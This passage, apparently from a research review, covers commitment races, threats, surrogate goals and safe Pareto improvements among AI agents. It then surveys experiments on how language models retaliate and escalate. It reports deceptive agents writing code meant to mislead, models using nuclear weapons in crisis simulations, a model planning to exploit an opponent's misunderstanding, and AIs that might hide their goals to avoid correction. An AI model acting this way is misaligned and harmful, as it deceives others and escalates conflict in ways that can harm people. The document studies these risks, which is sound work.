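The post's author first gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. A might add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that made an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This spares A a fight and doesn't seem to encourage extreme demands, since the opponent didn't know A would yield. But if agents generally reason this way, extreme demands made in ignorance succeed, and the race to commit first starts again. The author also came to doubt that an agent can think clearly about bargaining without accurately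 imagining its opponents, and imagining them accurately would let their commitments influence it.

### Refusing to reward early commitments

Agents could also remove the incentive to commit first. A commenter on the post argued that a machine that can no longer change its demand can't be deterred, but whoever decided to make it immovable could have been. If an agent predictably refuses unfair demands from such machines, nobody gains by building one to use against it. Hiding the machine's origins wouldn't help for long, because others would learn to suspect every immovable opponent.

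This works to the extent that opponents take A's refusal into account. Suppose every opponent would demand 8 if A were known to give in, leaving A with 2. If A refuses such demands, a fraction *u* of opponents insist anyway, and the rest agree to split equally. A then averages 5 − 10*u*, so refusing is better only if *u* is below 30 percent.

DiGiovanni sees no reason to be sure that it will be. A committed to refusing without looking at B's policy, because looking would have weakened A's position, and B may have avoided looking at A's policy for the same reason. Rejecting unfair demands with a probability that rises with their unfairness has the same weakness. It solves the problem if nearly everyone uses such a policy with compatible ideas of fairness, or if opponents adjust their demands to it, but agents that commit without seeing each other's policies can't count on either.

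### When the race is severe

Kokotajlo concedes that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but gives several reasons to expect AI systems to be more exposed to them. The fictional swordsman Inigo Montoya devotes his life to revenge only after his father's murder, whereas an AI could acquire such a commitment by altering its code. AI systems may also find it easier to make their commitments credible, and some may be so hard to retaliate against that they have little to fear from making threats. Concern for reputation might not deter them if they don't expect to live among powerful agents that punish weakness.

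The incentive to race also depends on what agents expect of each other. Suppose a fraction *r* of opponents would rather fight than accept 2, but will share equally with an agent that asks for half. The others accept whatever A demands. A does better by demanding 8 than by asking for half only if *r* is below about 23 percent, the same limit as for a developer whose demanding agents meet each other. The incentive to race is therefore weaker in a population where many agents resent exploitation, as long as they roughly agree on what counts as exploitation.

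Early commitments to retaliate against attacks are much safer than early commitments to demands, because two agents can both commit to retaliation without knowing about each other and still live in peace. They clash only if they disagree about what counts as an attack, or if one of them mistakenly believes it has been attacked. The danger grows if agents also commit to punishing refusals, hard bargaining and unequal offers, because they are more likely to disagree about these.

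An agent may also be able to commit early to some things and leave others open. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes partial commitments, such as writing strong norms of impartiality into an auditable document that governs an AI's behaviour. The developer could leave the actual demand open until the AI knows more about its counterparts. Those counterparts could verify the norms early, but the AI would still have an incentive to fix its demand before seeing theirs.

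## Keeping deterrence while reducing the damage

Even if agents choose their commitments carefully, some commitments will clash, and some attackers will ignore any threat. Smaller or slower retaliation limits the damage but may also deter less. Several researchers have therefore looked for arrangements in which agents bargain exactly as they would otherwise but destroy less when a threat fails.

### Safe Pareto improvements

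A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) illustrate the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain. Both delegates will raise an army in either case, because a country without one risks invasion.

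| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | (−3, −3) | (2, 0) |
| **A refrains** | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

Suppose both parliaments tell their delegates to raise no army. If both countries then demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. But the parliaments also tell the delegates to treat this clash as if it were worth −3 to each country. The delegates are then working with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that each country now gets 1 from a clash instead of −3.

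In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these figures, because the change can't hurt either country however often the delegates demand the desert. The argument assumes only that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

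Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can support any safe improvement as an equilibrium if the original play gives each side at least its individually rational payoff.

If each country expects the other to back down, neither will think an equal split is an improvement, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. A safe improvement avoids this dispute because the agents don't have to agree on who would have won. For the same reason, it doesn't help the victim of successful extortion. In the division example, (8, 2) stays (8, 2), because any change that helped B would hurt A.

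Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose a version in which the agents actually bear the losses from a clash. In the division example, the two payoffs total 10, or −10 if the agents fight. The agents could agree that if both insist, they will share peacefully and then pay 20 to an outsider. Each ends up with −5, as in a real fight, so neither has a reason to bargain differently. But they can sell the right to this payment in advance. If each insists 30 percent of the time, the right is worth 1.8, and selling it raises each agent's average payoff from 4.1 to 5. For this to work, the buyer must have no influence on the bargaining, the agents must not have committed to their strategies before the sale, and the price must stay hidden until they have finished bargaining.

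### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that a designer gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the designer values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann calls such a goal a "honeypot" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

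Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions for him. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

1. Bob makes his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements.
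2. Alice verifies this. She can now make either threat, at the same expense and with the same chance of success.
3. Bob gives her a reason to choose the harmless threat, for instance by making the agent slightly less likely to give in over advertisements.
4. Alice threatens to burn the money, and the agent gives in as often as it would have done before.
5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

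In the earlier example, where B threatens to damage A's property unless A pays 3, a surrogate goal raises A's average payoff without lowering B's. Suppose A gives in 70 percent of the time and B always carries out the threat if A refuses. Without a surrogate goal, A averages 6.1 and B averages 6.5. With one, a refusal leaves A with 10 instead of 4, so A averages 7.9 and B still averages 6.5. A policy of never giving in could also protect A, but it would leave B worse off.

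The agent does not strictly need a new desire. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks only for "concession equivalence", meaning that the agent gives in to the harmless threat as often as it would to a comparable real one. The agent could also treat burning $90 as equivalent to $100 of advertisements, to compensate Alice for the risk that it is only pretending to care about burned money.

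Alice has reason to worry about this, because once her threats are harmless, Bob would do best if his agent always refused. In the property example, A would then get 10 instead of 7.9. Alice therefore has to check for hidden overrides, just as B does when A claims to be vindictive. The two sides may also not know how attractive each threat is to the side making it, a problem Baumann raises in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. If B loses less by damaging A's property than A realises, B will ignore the surrogate.

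Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents, so it changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips and lets others see the change. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having as many paperclips as possible.

This resembles a surrogate goal, since in both cases an attack on the new goal does no damage to the original one. But Bob's agent cares no more about the surrogate than about the real harm, whereas the paperclip maximiser gives itself an enormous aversion to green paperclips, so anyone who can make them could extort a great deal from it. An attack would also serve its original goals, so anyone who still held those goals would have a reason to provoke its enemies. The method also fails against an enemy that dislikes paperclips rather than the agent.

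### Simulated conflict

Agents can also agree to replace a war with a simulation of it. Each side bargains as it otherwise would, and if they fail to agree, both honour the result of the simulated war. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a simple version in which two parties that would otherwise fight over territory hold a lottery instead. Each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

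In the earlier example of two countries disputing a territory, war is worth 0.2 to country 1 and 0.6 to country 2 if its army is strong. The lottery is worth 0.3 and 0.7, because it avoids the losses from fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat and "counting coup" as historical precedents. Counting coup was a custom of Plains peoples in North America in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy without killing him.

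The losing side has to accept the result, though. If country 2 loses the lottery, it gets nothing, but it could still expect 0.6 from a real war. A commitment to honour the simulation, like a commitment to retaliate, must therefore hold when breaking it is most tempting.

Simulated retaliation also weakens deterrence in the example, because if B knows that A will only pretend to retaliate, B can attack and keep its 8. To preserve deterrence, B must either leave the decision whether to attack to a delegate that minds a simulated loss as much as a real one, or agree to give up something real if it loses in the simulation.

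The agents may also replace only the worst part of a conflict. In one of the Center's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over these values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under the proposed agreement, both keep their demands, but if they clash, each tries to take over without using the device, which makes the conflict far less destructive.

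### Whether agents would agree to this

If everyone adopts a safe Pareto improvement, everyone benefits, but this doesn't guarantee that each agent will want to adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues study the question for programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default way of bargaining and a set of settlements that it would accept if the defaults clashed. Their results rest on these conditions:

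- The players choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly.
- Each player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If no settlement is reached, others treat its program as they would have treated its default.
- Each player is certain that if it adds certain modest settlements to its set, the other side won't respond by withdrawing settlements that it would otherwise have accepted.
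- If two programs have the same expected payoff, a player chooses the one that is more willing to renegotiate.

Under these conditions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both sides at least 2 in the division example. After a clash, A accepts any settlement that gives B exactly 2 and A at least 2, and B accepts the reverse. Both accept (2, 2), so they can always fall back on it instead of (−5, −5). They may settle on something better, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players don't always have an incentive to do so.

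The settlements are modest because A offers B no more than B would have got by giving in completely. B therefore does no better by fighting an A that insists than by yielding to it. But B no longer does worse by fighting either, which leads to the first of several problems discussed in the Center's agenda.

#### Harder demands

When a fight was worth −5, B had a good reason to yield to an agent that might insist. With a fallback worth 2 in place of the fight, B does at least as well by insisting as by yielding, and does better if A yields (8 instead of 5). If both agents still insist 30 percent of the time, the fallback raises their average payoff from 4.1 to about 4.7. But if both start insisting every time, each gets only 2, which is less than the 4.1 they averaged without the fallback.

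The Center expects agents to join such an arrangement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It considers two definitions of this condition. Under "participation independence", A demands what it would have demanded if B had not joined. Under "foreknowledge independence", A demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that B would not join. Suppose A demands 60 percent from everybody because it expects most to join, but would have demanded 50 percent from B had it known that B would not. A's demand then meets the first definition but not the second.

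The second condition may require designers to install a surrogate goal before anyone decides what to demand. Once Bob's agent has the goal of preventing money from being burned, it has a reason to bargain cautiously. Bob himself would lose nothing if a harmless threat were carried out, so he might choose a much more aggressive policy.

#### Rival improvements

Agents may agree to avoid a war but disagree about what should replace it. In the desert example, each country would prefer an arrangement that gave it the whole desert after a clash. Either arrangement would be better than war for both countries if it also compensated the loser, but they would then have to bargain over which one to adopt.

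DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting programs accept sets of settlements instead of insisting on one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that an agent can usually benefit even if it accepts whichever safe improvement the other side prefers. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements much more common, but they also tended to make choosing one harder because the agents' favourites differed more.

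#### Counterfactuals that nobody can verify

B may see that A demands 60 percent without knowing what A would have demanded if B had refused to join. In a program game, B can work this out from A's code, but it may not be able to if A is a large neural network. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. Watching would reveal whether A had used a forbidden weapon, but not whether A had raised its demands because the weapon was forbidden.

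The Center suggests that A could instead build a delegate with a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to it. B would then only have to verify the change of goal. Whether this would be enough is still an open question.

#### Early commitments that rule it out

An agent that has irrevocably committed itself to real retaliation can't later accept a substitute. Well-meant safety rules could have the same effect. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have allowed the AI to adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans, although others would have to make sure the AI didn't abuse this exception.

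Waiting too long to commit is also risky, because the opponent may already have made a commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that neither side commits first, and the Center is still working out what changes if one does. The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements anyway, but that the stakes are high enough to justify making this more likely.

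### Whether a vindictive agent could accept a substitute

These arrangements treat destruction as a loss to both sides, but a vindictive agent sees part of it as a gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that spite makes an agent see conflict as less harmful and victory as more rewarding. It doesn't discuss simulated conflict, but the deterrence example shows how spite could cause problems there.

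Suppose A's satisfaction is proportional to the harm it does, and lowering B's payoff by 7 is worth 4 to A. After an attack, A values real retaliation at 8 (its payoff of 4 plus 4 in satisfaction). Symbolic retaliation would leave A with 7 and B with 8. This is better than real retaliation by A's original goals (7 versus 4) but worse by its present goals (7 versus 8), so A refuses. A change that is a safe improvement for A's designer may therefore not be one for A.

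A might accept a substitute that really hurts B. For example, B could agree that if it attacks, it will give 6 to a third party. B would end up with 2 instead of 1, and A would keep its 7 because it wouldn't have to fight. Since A also enjoys B's loss, it would value this outcome at about 10.4. That is more than the 10 it gets from peace, so A would have a reason to provoke an attack.

A could remove this temptation by agreeing to give up 1 of its own payoff whenever B pays. A would then value a punished attack at about 9.4, less than peace but more than real retaliation. Measured by the original goals, a punished attack would result in (6, 2) instead of (4, 1). Attacking is still a mistake for B if B is at least 50 percent sure that A will enforce the payment. The threshold for real retaliation is 43 percent.

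Whether a surrogate goal would satisfy A depends on whom A blames. If B's delegate has been built to hate the loss of some worthless object, destroying the object frustrates the delegate. That may be enough if A blames the delegate, but if A blames B, it will look for something B values.

A designer could deal with this before making A vindictive, by making it want wrongdoers to receive an agreed penalty rather than to suffer. An AI that became vindictive by accident would probably have no such limit, and might not want one added.

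### Training agents to punish without wanting harm

Developers might avoid the problem by training agents that can punish but have no desire to. In an earlier report on spite, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that where agents train against each other, developers could select them by their own scores instead of by whether they beat their rivals, because ranking rewards agents for harming each other. It also suggests replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, removing games in which toughness makes others back down, and rewarding agents for benefiting others.

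For agents that learn by imitation, developers could filter out examples of pointless revenge and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in conflicts. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them.

To apply such penalties, developers have to distinguish spite from justified punishment. The Center considers this unsolved and wants clearer ideas of what would count as evidence of spite. It suggests examining an agent's reasons for punishing. Testing whether an agent punishes when nobody could ever find out may not be enough, because an updateless agent might do so even if it isn't spiteful.

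A more revealing test may be to offer the agent two punishments that deter equally well and are equally burdensome to the agent, but one of which hurts the wrongdoer more. An agent that wants only deterrence has no reason to prefer the crueller one. Its response to a credible offer of simulated conflict could provide similar evidence. Neither test would be conclusive if the agent knew it was being tested or doubted that the milder punishment would work.

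Because agents tend to preserve their preferences, the Center hopes reducing spite could have lasting benefits even if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. But it is not confident that this is possible, and the difficulty depends on how training shapes goals.

Motives that form early in training might strongly influence an AI's final goals. Developers would then have to predict which motives each kind of training produces and how these combine into a goal. An AI might learn to harm others in many situations during training and still end up with no desire to harm them, or the reverse. Alternatively, early motives might matter little, and the final goal might depend mainly on what training rewards and which solutions neural networks find most easily. Less competitive scoring could still help then, but not if training tends to produce AIs that hide their real goals and behave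 well only to avoid correction.

Even if training produces an agent without spite, an agent that can edit its goals may add revenge later. If A has no taste for harm but still gains 3 by deterring an attack, it has the same reason to change itself that Omohundro described. A is more likely to stay free of spite if it can protect itself by other means.

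## Experiments with language models that threaten, punish or read each other's code

Most current AI agents run on language models, which can write programs, negotiate and explain their choices. Researchers can therefore put these models in some of the situations that game theorists had only described. The experiments below measure how well models read each other's strategies, how they respond to being cheated, and what they do with threats. None of the experiments let a model make agent A's full choice, which is whether to become vindictive and prove it to an opponent.

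### Reading another agent's program

An agent's code can deter another agent only if the other agent can tell what the code will do. Ordinary programs used to be very bad at predicting this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models do much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing names removed, and 84 percent with every name scrambled.

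In the earlier example with noisy readings, a vindictive disposition began to benefit A once B read A correctly more than two thirds of the time, so this accuracy looks high enough. But the question doesn't cover whether a program punishes defection, which is what B most needs to know. Tit for tat and a program that never punishes anyone get the same label, because neither defects against a constant cooperator. The programs also came from a research library, where nobody had much reason to disguise them.

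### Programs that language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each agent submitted a program that could read the other program's code before making its ten moves. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the other's previous one and the results. The researchers ran this ten times each for the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 whenever the other player takes one.

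Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some (the cooperative agents) to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Every type generally did best against the cooperative agents, so there was moderate exploitation. GPT-4o classified the tactics and found that the cooperative agents relied mainly on countermeasures, while the deceptive agents tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to make much use of code written to mislead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat.

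This cooperation mostly differed from the kind that the theory of program games describes. After the first round, the programs largely stopped reading each other's code while playing. The agents studied it between rounds instead, and wrote more than 90 percent of their later programs in response to the opponent's last one. Each program also bound its agent for only ten moves. Agents could see each other's code but not the instructions behind it, so a deceptive agent could show a harmless program and replace it in the next round.

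Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which agents with higher payoffs became more common. The pure payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on cooperative agents or on deceptive ones. Since one model wrote all the programs, the results are weak evidence of how agents from different developers would treat each other.

Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one agent's code to respond as well as possible to the other agent's fixed code, guided by the payoffs and by tests that the code ran properly. This worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents forage together on a grid. The tasks rewarded working together, so they don't show whether such agents would punish anyone. In the division example, an agent rewritten this way could do badly because it would give in to any program that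 always insists.

### Punishment rules written in English

Glass replaced code with short documents in ordinary language. One player reads the other player's document, then decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the documents and made each decision. In the first tournament, nine strategies played each other and copies of themselves in both roles.

The winner, "Mirror", shares with any agent that would share with it. "Cooperation coalition", which punishes exploiters and any agent too generous towards them, finished just behind. "Generous", which always shares, came second to last, and "Selfish", which never shares, came last.

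The extra punishment made almost no difference to the coalition's score. Under Glass's scoring rule, if the sum is 60, Mirror scores 59.1 points and the coalition 59.0. The coalition gained about 3.4 points by sharing with five fewer strategies than Mirror did, but it lost about the same amount because "Chivalry" refused to share with it. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from a harmless player, so it and the coalition treat each other as wrongdoers, like the two AIs that go to war over different definitions of bullying.

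The coalition's rule was also hard to apply. Generous was the only strategy that shared with Selfish, yet Claude had the coalition take from four others that had refused Selfish. A broad reading of "too generous" may explain some of this, but Glass warns that aggressive rules sometimes misfire against cooperative opponents when the judge misreads them, so false alarms can happen without any sensor failure.

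Claude was following written rules, so we can't infer its own inclinations from the tournament. Punishing someone by taking the money also earns more in that round than sharing it, whereas retaliation in the deterrence example brings no immediate profit.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models made nearly 32,000 moves. The models knew the chance that each round would be the last. The table shows how often three of them, after cooperating with a player that cheated, cooperated again in the next round.

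| Tournament | OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) | Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 percent chance of ending each round** | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| **25 percent chance of ending** | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| **10 percent, with a random player always present** | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| **10 percent, mostly against other language models** | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Google's model retaliated almost every time, while Anthropic's usually forgave. In the last tournament, where successful players multiplied, Anthropic's model still went from four copies to five, while Google's went from four to six and OpenAI's fell to three. Toughness also had mixed results in the negotiations described earlier.

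These figures are not fixed traits of the models. OpenAI's model forgave three times as often in the last tournament as in the first, although the chance of ending was the same in both. The researchers ran each tournament only once, with small models that developers have since replaced.

One tournament had a 75 percent chance of ending after every round. Google's model cooperated only 2 percent of the time and grew from two copies to 16 out of 24, while OpenAI's cooperated 96 percent of the time and died out. OpenAI's model still retaliated in about five of the six cases where another player cheated it and the match went on. This looks a little like revenge, because the match would probably end before retaliation could do the model much good, and the model otherwise gave up the gain from cheating. But six cases are very few, and the model may just have stopped giving up that gain for a player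 that would not do the same.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models in simulated conflicts and found that most of them escalated, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Studies from 2026 have tested newer models in more detail.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Every game included nuclear threats or alerts. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme.

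Gemini did what it had announced about half the time, and the other two nearly three quarters of the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but 60 to 70 percent of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. Payne reports no bluffs among its most extreme actions. But he seems to sort moves by the action taken, so an empty threat of nuclear war would appear among the mild actions, 13 percent of which fell short of what Claude had announced.

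Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 percent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. But most of these threats came during a fight already under way, and when a threat prevents an attack, there is no attack to count. The 25 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated after milder moves. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which may have discouraged concessions.

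GPT-5.2's results come closest to the deterrence example. Its opponents learned that it would hold back, so they pressed it, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Opponents that had relied on its earlier restraint misjudged it badly, which supports Leskelä's worry that past conduct is a poor guide to behavior once the stakes rise.

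Payne also argues that credible threats on both sides can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the gap in length may only reflect a difference between the models.

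In 86 percent of games, the simulation replaced at least one action with a more aggressive one and told only the model whose action it had changed. Some models then planned to profit from the misunderstanding instead of correcting it. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. An agent that exploits its own accidents in this way will not show the contrition that ends feuds in repeated games.

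Payne's two studies suggest that it is hard to predict how a model will retaliate from who developed it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the prisoner's dilemma, but Payne calls its Claude Sonnet 4, tested in the other study, a "calculating hawk". The games are too different to show whether this contrast comes from the models or the situations.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for advice instead of having them play out a crisis. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of the time. Almost all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation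 (58 percent) and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons (1.9 percent).

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An inconsistent agent can still deter B, but B would learn little from testing it once. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so a test with one country may not predict advice to another. Because each scenario was a single question, no model had to decide later whether to carry out its threat.

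### Surrogate goals and rash commitments

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow the surrogate goal described earlier. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether models gave in to both equally often.

Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Two other approaches worked about equally well. One was to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on examples. The other used three separate prompts:

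1. The model decides whether the threat is aimed at the surrogate goal.
2. If it is, the model rewrites it as the corresponding real threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The last step never mentions burning money, so the model cannot reason that the threat is harmless and refuse. This removes one source of the temptation that worried Alice, although she would still need to check that nothing else in the system overrides the answer. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. When money was burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's behaviour by 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent after fine-tuning.

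No agent played Alice, the threatener, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threatener would verify the goal or choose the harmless threat. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude 3 generation) date from before 2025. The researchers also had to write elaborate instructions to make the test meaningful, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in just as readily to pointless ones.

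There is even less evidence on commitment races. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether they look for alternatives first when they have the time and tools. It wants to move from conversations to negotiations between agents, possibly in Payne's crisis simulation. So far it mainly reports an informal impression that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given background material. It also thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts.

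### Whether any of this is revenge

None of these experiments can distinguish retaliation chosen for its effects from retaliation that serves no further purpose. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Glass's game, the punisher gains immediately. The final turn of a crisis game seems a better test because nothing done then can influence the opponent later, but a strike can still change who wins. Two of Payne's games ended with nuclear strikes exactly at the deadline, launched by models that were facing defeat and could still win by striking.

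The models' explanations don't settle the matter either. In one game, Claude justified a large escalation by saying that rivals around the world would otherwise see it give way under pressure. This is an instrumental reason, but no other country was playing, and the stated reason may not have produced the choice.

The deterrence example suggests a more direct test. A researcher could tell a model that an attack has already happened, that the encounter is over and that nobody will ever learn what it does next. The model can then accept a payoff of 7, or retaliate and get 4. In a second version, the same loss results from an accident. A model that gives up 3 to retaliate for the attack but not for the accident would be responding to a wrong, though an updateless agent might do the same. Before calling this tendency a standing disposition, the researcher would have to repeat the test in different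 words and give the model a chance to remove the tendency.
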